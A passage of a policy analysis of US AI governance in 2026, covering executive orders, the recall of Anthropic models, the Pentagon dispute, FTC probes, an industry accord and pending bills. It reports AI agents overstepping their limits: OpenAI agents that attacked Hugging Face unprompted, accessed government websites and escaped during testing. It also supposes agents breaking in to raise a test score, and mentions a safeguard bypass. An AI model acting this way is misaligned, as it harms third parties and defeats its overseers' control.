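Trump's example of Google building in Finland also weakens his argument, because Finland belongs to the European Union, whose AI Act imposes heavier duties on frontier models than any American federal law. The act covers models that companies offer in Europe wherever they trained them. A company can't avoid it by putting its data center in Texas, so rules on models are largely separate from decisions about where to build.

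A mandatory test before release could reduce investment if it often delayed products for many months, since a lab that can't sell its model has less money for chips. A limit on the pace of training is a greater threat to investment. In the short run, a lab could use its idle training chips to serve waiting customers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply." But much of the investment is a bet on far more capable models. If a pacing agreement postponed those models by years, some of the planned data centers would no longer be worth building.

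Limits on building data centers directly reduce investment, at least where they apply. If New York refuses a data center and Pennsylvania accepts it, the country loses little more than some time and a better location, but if twenty states refuse, companies run out of good sites. Even without a general ban, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Trump's warning about the Golden Goose is therefore a much stronger reply to state moratoriums than to OpenAI's list of safety rules.

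### The cost of an accident

People who want guardrails reply that an accident could do more economic harm than the rules would. In his forecast of a runaway swarm, Amodei put the damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the damage were $300 billion, a testing rule that costs $1 billion a year would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such an accident by a third of a percentage point. A limit on pace that cost the $73 billion calculated above would have to lower that chance by 24 points, which would be much harder to achieve. The economic case for cheap rules is therefore easy to make, but the case for slowing down depends on disasters much larger than $300 billion, including the ones Coxon fears.

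An accident can also turn the public against an industry. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators believed it had withheld information about the accident. General Motors gave up on its robotaxis a year later, after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo, a competitor, kept operating in the same city and expanded, so the damage fell mainly on Cruise, which had lost the regulators' trust.

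The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no known deaths, but it hurt the whole nuclear power industry. The federal government did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. High costs also contributed, and had led utilities to cancel orders before the accident. Opponents of regulation can also point out that stricter safety rules added to those costs, and that badly designed guardrails could raise costs for AI too.

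Another limit of the argument from backlash is that alignment tests won't reassure people who are worried about their electricity bills. A company that wants to build in their town would do better to pay for its own power.

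## What did the administration do about AI-enabled hacking while it opposed new rules?

Trump opposed new AI laws, but his administration repeatedly intervened in the industry. Three months before he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president, he signed an executive order to prepare the country for models that are very good at hacking. Ten days later, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over limits on how the military could use Claude, and by October federal investigators were demanding documents about safety incidents from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

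### Hackers with AI, and AI that hacks

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model can find very complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, which would save an attacker a lot of time. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of flaws. The company gave it to selected organizations so they could repair their software before attackers got a similar tool.

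Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

Holding back one model only delays the spread of AI hacking tools. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that experts soon realized other companies, including some in China, had similar tools or would have them before long. Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American hacking tests suggest that China did not yet have such tools in July.

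OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month without anyone asking them to, whereas people feared that a criminal or a foreign government would use Mythos to break into computers. More incidents like the Hugging Face attack came to light in September. According to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had tried to get into an Australian government site, and then that they had accessed the websites of three US federal agencies. On Monday, September 28, OpenAI canceled the release of its latest model.

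The measures of June 2026 deal almost entirely with hackers who use AI, rather than AI agents that attack on their own. To defend against either, a government needs to know what a model can do. For the agents, it also needs to know what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to attack, which is harder to test.

### The June 2 order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." Much of the rest is about cyber defense. The order gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian government networks, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate how software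 flaws are found and fixes distributed. Coordination is useful because dozens of organizations may now scan the same program at once and overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports.

The order also calls for agencies to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as *covered frontier models*. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

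The 30 days in the order end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no waiting period between then and a public release. Sheehan and others described this slightly differently, as a test 30 days before a model's public release.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Latham & Watkins called the order "light-touch" in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), and that is fair for the order itself.

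*Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not publish it or say when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking benchmark could help a developer train to its exact threshold or show a foreign government what American officials worry about, but those risks are a poor reason to hide the procedure as well.

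This framework, even if well run, could have missed the attack on Hugging Face. The benchmarks measure hacking ability, and the access period comes shortly before a release, but OpenAI's agents got out while the company was still testing them. A developer may ask the government about a model earlier but doesn't have to.

### The June 5 memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government that do national security work. It directs them to adopt frontier models faster and to buy from several suppliers. They must also make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it materially without the government's approval.

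Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also requires testing of the systems agencies adopt. It gives intelligence and defense officials 120 days to develop partnerships that help willing AI companies protect their technology, including from distillation.

Klare sees the order and the memorandum as signs of a more cautious administration, citing the testing and a ban on unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare is right that the government demanded a lot of testing for AI it would use itself. But a ban on surveillance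 that is already unlawful adds little protection, and the restriction on suppliers removes a protection, because a company can no longer switch off its model if it objects to how an agency uses it.

### The recall of Fable and Mythos

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone, the same week it had released Fable to the public. In *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), the Associated Press called the directive the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

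According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way past the safeguards that keep users from the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if every company had to meet this standard, nobody could release a new model.

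Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger. Anthropic admitted that no safeguard in the industry is perfect and that someone would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. An official who believed someone had already found one would have had good reason to act within hours.

The legal basis was weaker. Commerce often tells chip companies by private letter that they need a license to supply a particular Chinese customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that using such a letter against every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

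Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

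On June 26, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including looking for security risks and addressing them proactively. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers use the word much more strictly, since a model can serve American interests and still ignore its instructions.

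The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similarly but less strictly that June. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model first to a small group of vetted partners. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum's rule about suppliers grew out of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use." He gave Amodei until February 27 to agree, and Anthropic refused the day before. This account comes from the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

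On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk," and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The label was meant for suppliers that could endanger the department's systems, for example by sabotaging them. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed.

In late August, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that designating the company a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department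 considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it lets the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote in November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

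The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in tools that will work during a war. But it could have protected that interest by buying from a competitor, without applying a label that also keeps its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. This dispute is also the weakest support for Trump's boast that he stopped Amodei from doing bad things, because Amodei had insisted on two guardrails.

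### Does the government already have enough power?

Trump wrote on September 14 that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies," as Roytburg quotes him. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that he considered the industry already regulated. The government does have strong powers, and it had used several of them.

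| Existing power | Use in 2026 | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal laws on hacking and fraud | The June order made AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors | Break-ins by an agent that no person intended |
| Export controls | Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A dangerous model that only Americans work with |
| Federal purchasing | The Pentagon excluded Claude | Labs that can do without government contracts |
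| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI | Risky research that involves no consumers |

The criminal laws work well against people. Someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand. But the main federal hacking law applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. If a lab's AI agents break into another company's computers while trying to raise a test score, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone intended it. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but a lawsuit comes after the damage and would do little about an accident too large for any company to pay for.

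News came out on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent both companies demands for documents on October 14.

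Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). These details come from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation, who also expected the FTC to send demands to other AI organizations and compel executives to testify.

The FTC could act against a lab that advertised safeguards it did not have, because that would be ordinary deception. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It typically obtains an order first and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. That can take years, a long time in an industry where an adviser to Trump said that "every month counts." Facebook, for example, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion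 for violating it.

None of these powers requires a lab to test a model for dangerous behavior before using it, or to tell the federal government promptly when an agent escapes. Export controls can keep customers from using a model, but that doesn't address agents with no customers, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Trump could probably find a legal way to punish almost any frontier lab, but he would first have to know what it had done. California requires incident reports, but federal officials depend largely on voluntary disclosures, tips from competitors, and investigations that begin after something has gone wrong.

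### Is this a light touch?

"Light-touch" describes the administration's industry-wide rules but not its treatment of Anthropic. On June 2, Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, a private letter from Commerce caused Anthropic to lose its best product for nearly three weeks. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because the disclaimer covers only part of the order and Commerce used a different law. But a company reading the order when it was signed would not have expected to need a license ten days later.

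A supporter could say that light regulation should work this way. The government leaves most companies alone and steps in only when it sees a specific danger. It can also reverse a decision quickly, as Commerce did when it let some partners back in after two weeks. A statute written in 2024 would have contained nothing about a model like Mythos. Mayer Brown notes that the letters did not rule out a better-defined control later, once officials knew which abilities worried them.

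That is a good argument for having emergency powers, though a weaker one for relying on them alone. Just Security argues that a government without broader safety rules may have no option except one-off private directives, which leave everyone else guessing what the threat was. The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call," as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

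In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

In August, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand, used Trump's argument about competition with China to criticize his administration. In a letter that Gioino quotes, they complained of an "unpredictable approach" and warned that customers who could lose an American model overnight would switch to Chinese ones. They asked the administration to state its standards, its legal authority, which agencies decide and how a company can appeal.

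Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, which he said the senators were missing. DoorDash, a delivery company, planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese models to save money. But Bresnick agreed that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" makes the problem worse. He had also heard talk that Beijing might bar foreigners from its most advanced models, so a company that switches to avoid sudden restrictions may face them anyway.

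A mandatory 30-day test could easily disrupt a lab less than a sudden recall, because the lab can schedule the test and finish it before customers build anything on the model. Trump shortened the voluntary review from 90 days to 30 to protect the American lead, then took one of the country's best models away from paying customers. If predictable rules hurt the US in its competition with China, sudden recalls should hurt it at least as much.

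### The September 29 accord

The FTC's investigation became public one day after industry leaders had lunch with Trump at the White House. The guests included Amodei, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Trump sat between Musk and Huang. Earlier that day, Trump had promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

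After lunch, Trump announced an accord whose title is roughly "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibility," as translated from the Korean in 정 (2026), *트럼프, AI 기업 수장과 오찬...'백악관 SI 협약' 서명*. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls," hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. According to 정, the controls are partly meant to keep AI from getting into other people's systems without permission, as happened at Hugging Face.

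*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise." He planned to name someone to oversee it. He also said the Justice Department and the FBI were already at work, and he saw no need for more federal regulation.

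These promises closely resemble the financial safeguards at listed American companies, which have internal controls over bookkeeping, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board. Enron, an energy company, had an outside auditor and an audit committee before it collapsed in 2001, but the auditor, which Enron paid tens of millions of dollars a year, approved misleading accounts. Congress responded with a law that created a regulator for auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false financial reports. The accord includes auditors and committees but no such regulator or penalties.

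It does have some value. An auditor can find a problem that managers have missed, and a board that receives a bad report can't later claim it didn't know. A public promise might even become indirectly enforceable, because the FTC could treat a company as deceptive if it advertised such controls and never adopted them. The accord also states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

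Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing," and Mike Johnson, who also attended, welcomed their agreement on standards. Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had already argued that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Amodei signed but was less enthusiastic, saying that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion."

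The accord included a weaker version of his first step. An outside auditor who checks a lab's controls may see much less than a resident evaluator with an employee's access, and the auditor's reports go to the lab's own board. The promises described above don't limit the pace of development or require companies to tell the government about incidents.

The harshest response came from the left, where Aronoff (2026), in *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*, accused Trump and the executives of sharing a "sense of total impunity." That goes too far, because Trump's administration had recalled Anthropic's models in June, but it fairly describes a promise that carries no penalty if broken.

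### The autumn attacks and the bills in Congress

Criminals increasingly used AI over the following weeks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). On December 5 the FBI warned that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

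These attacks do not clearly support the rules that Trump rejected. The British agency found attackers using cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models, and thought that good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to pass a test before release would not stop a criminal who has downloaded a different model. The parts of the June order about patching software and protecting hospitals address this problem better than a limit on the pace of training would.

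Anthropic and OpenAI issued the other warning of December 5, announcing in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate danger to the public, withheld the methods and had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

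This is the best example so far of the self-policing Trump had praised. Both labs found something dangerous and acted responsibly without a new federal law requiring it. The episode also shows how much the government can gain from an early warning. A less careful lab could have kept a similar discovery secret or published it.

Congress was already working on AI legislation in June, when the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws. By December 4, three major proposals for regulating frontier models had been made, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

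The three bills differ in how far they go beyond that. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, who had signed Gillibrand's letter, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released. This is full licensing, and it is the closest of the three to the "FDA for AI" that Sacks warned against. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable for harm their models do to others without being instructed to. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

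Any of these bills not passed by early January 2027 would have to start again in the new Congress. Trump could also veto any that passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### What do Americans want?

In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Another 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Majorities of both parties preferred keeping the rules (Gallup, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 2025).

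In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. About 58% worried more that it would not go far enough, nearly three times as many as worried that it would go too far (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Both surveys predate Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, which have probably made people more worried. The surveys' wording matters more than their age. Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not China, so people could choose the rules while assuming that America would stay ahead. "Rules for AI safety and data security" also covers everything from a privacy notice to a license, and a person who wants the first may not want the second. The 80% is strong evidence against Trump's view that AI needs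 no guardrail beyond the president, but it does not measure how many Americans would accept a slowdown if it let China take the lead.
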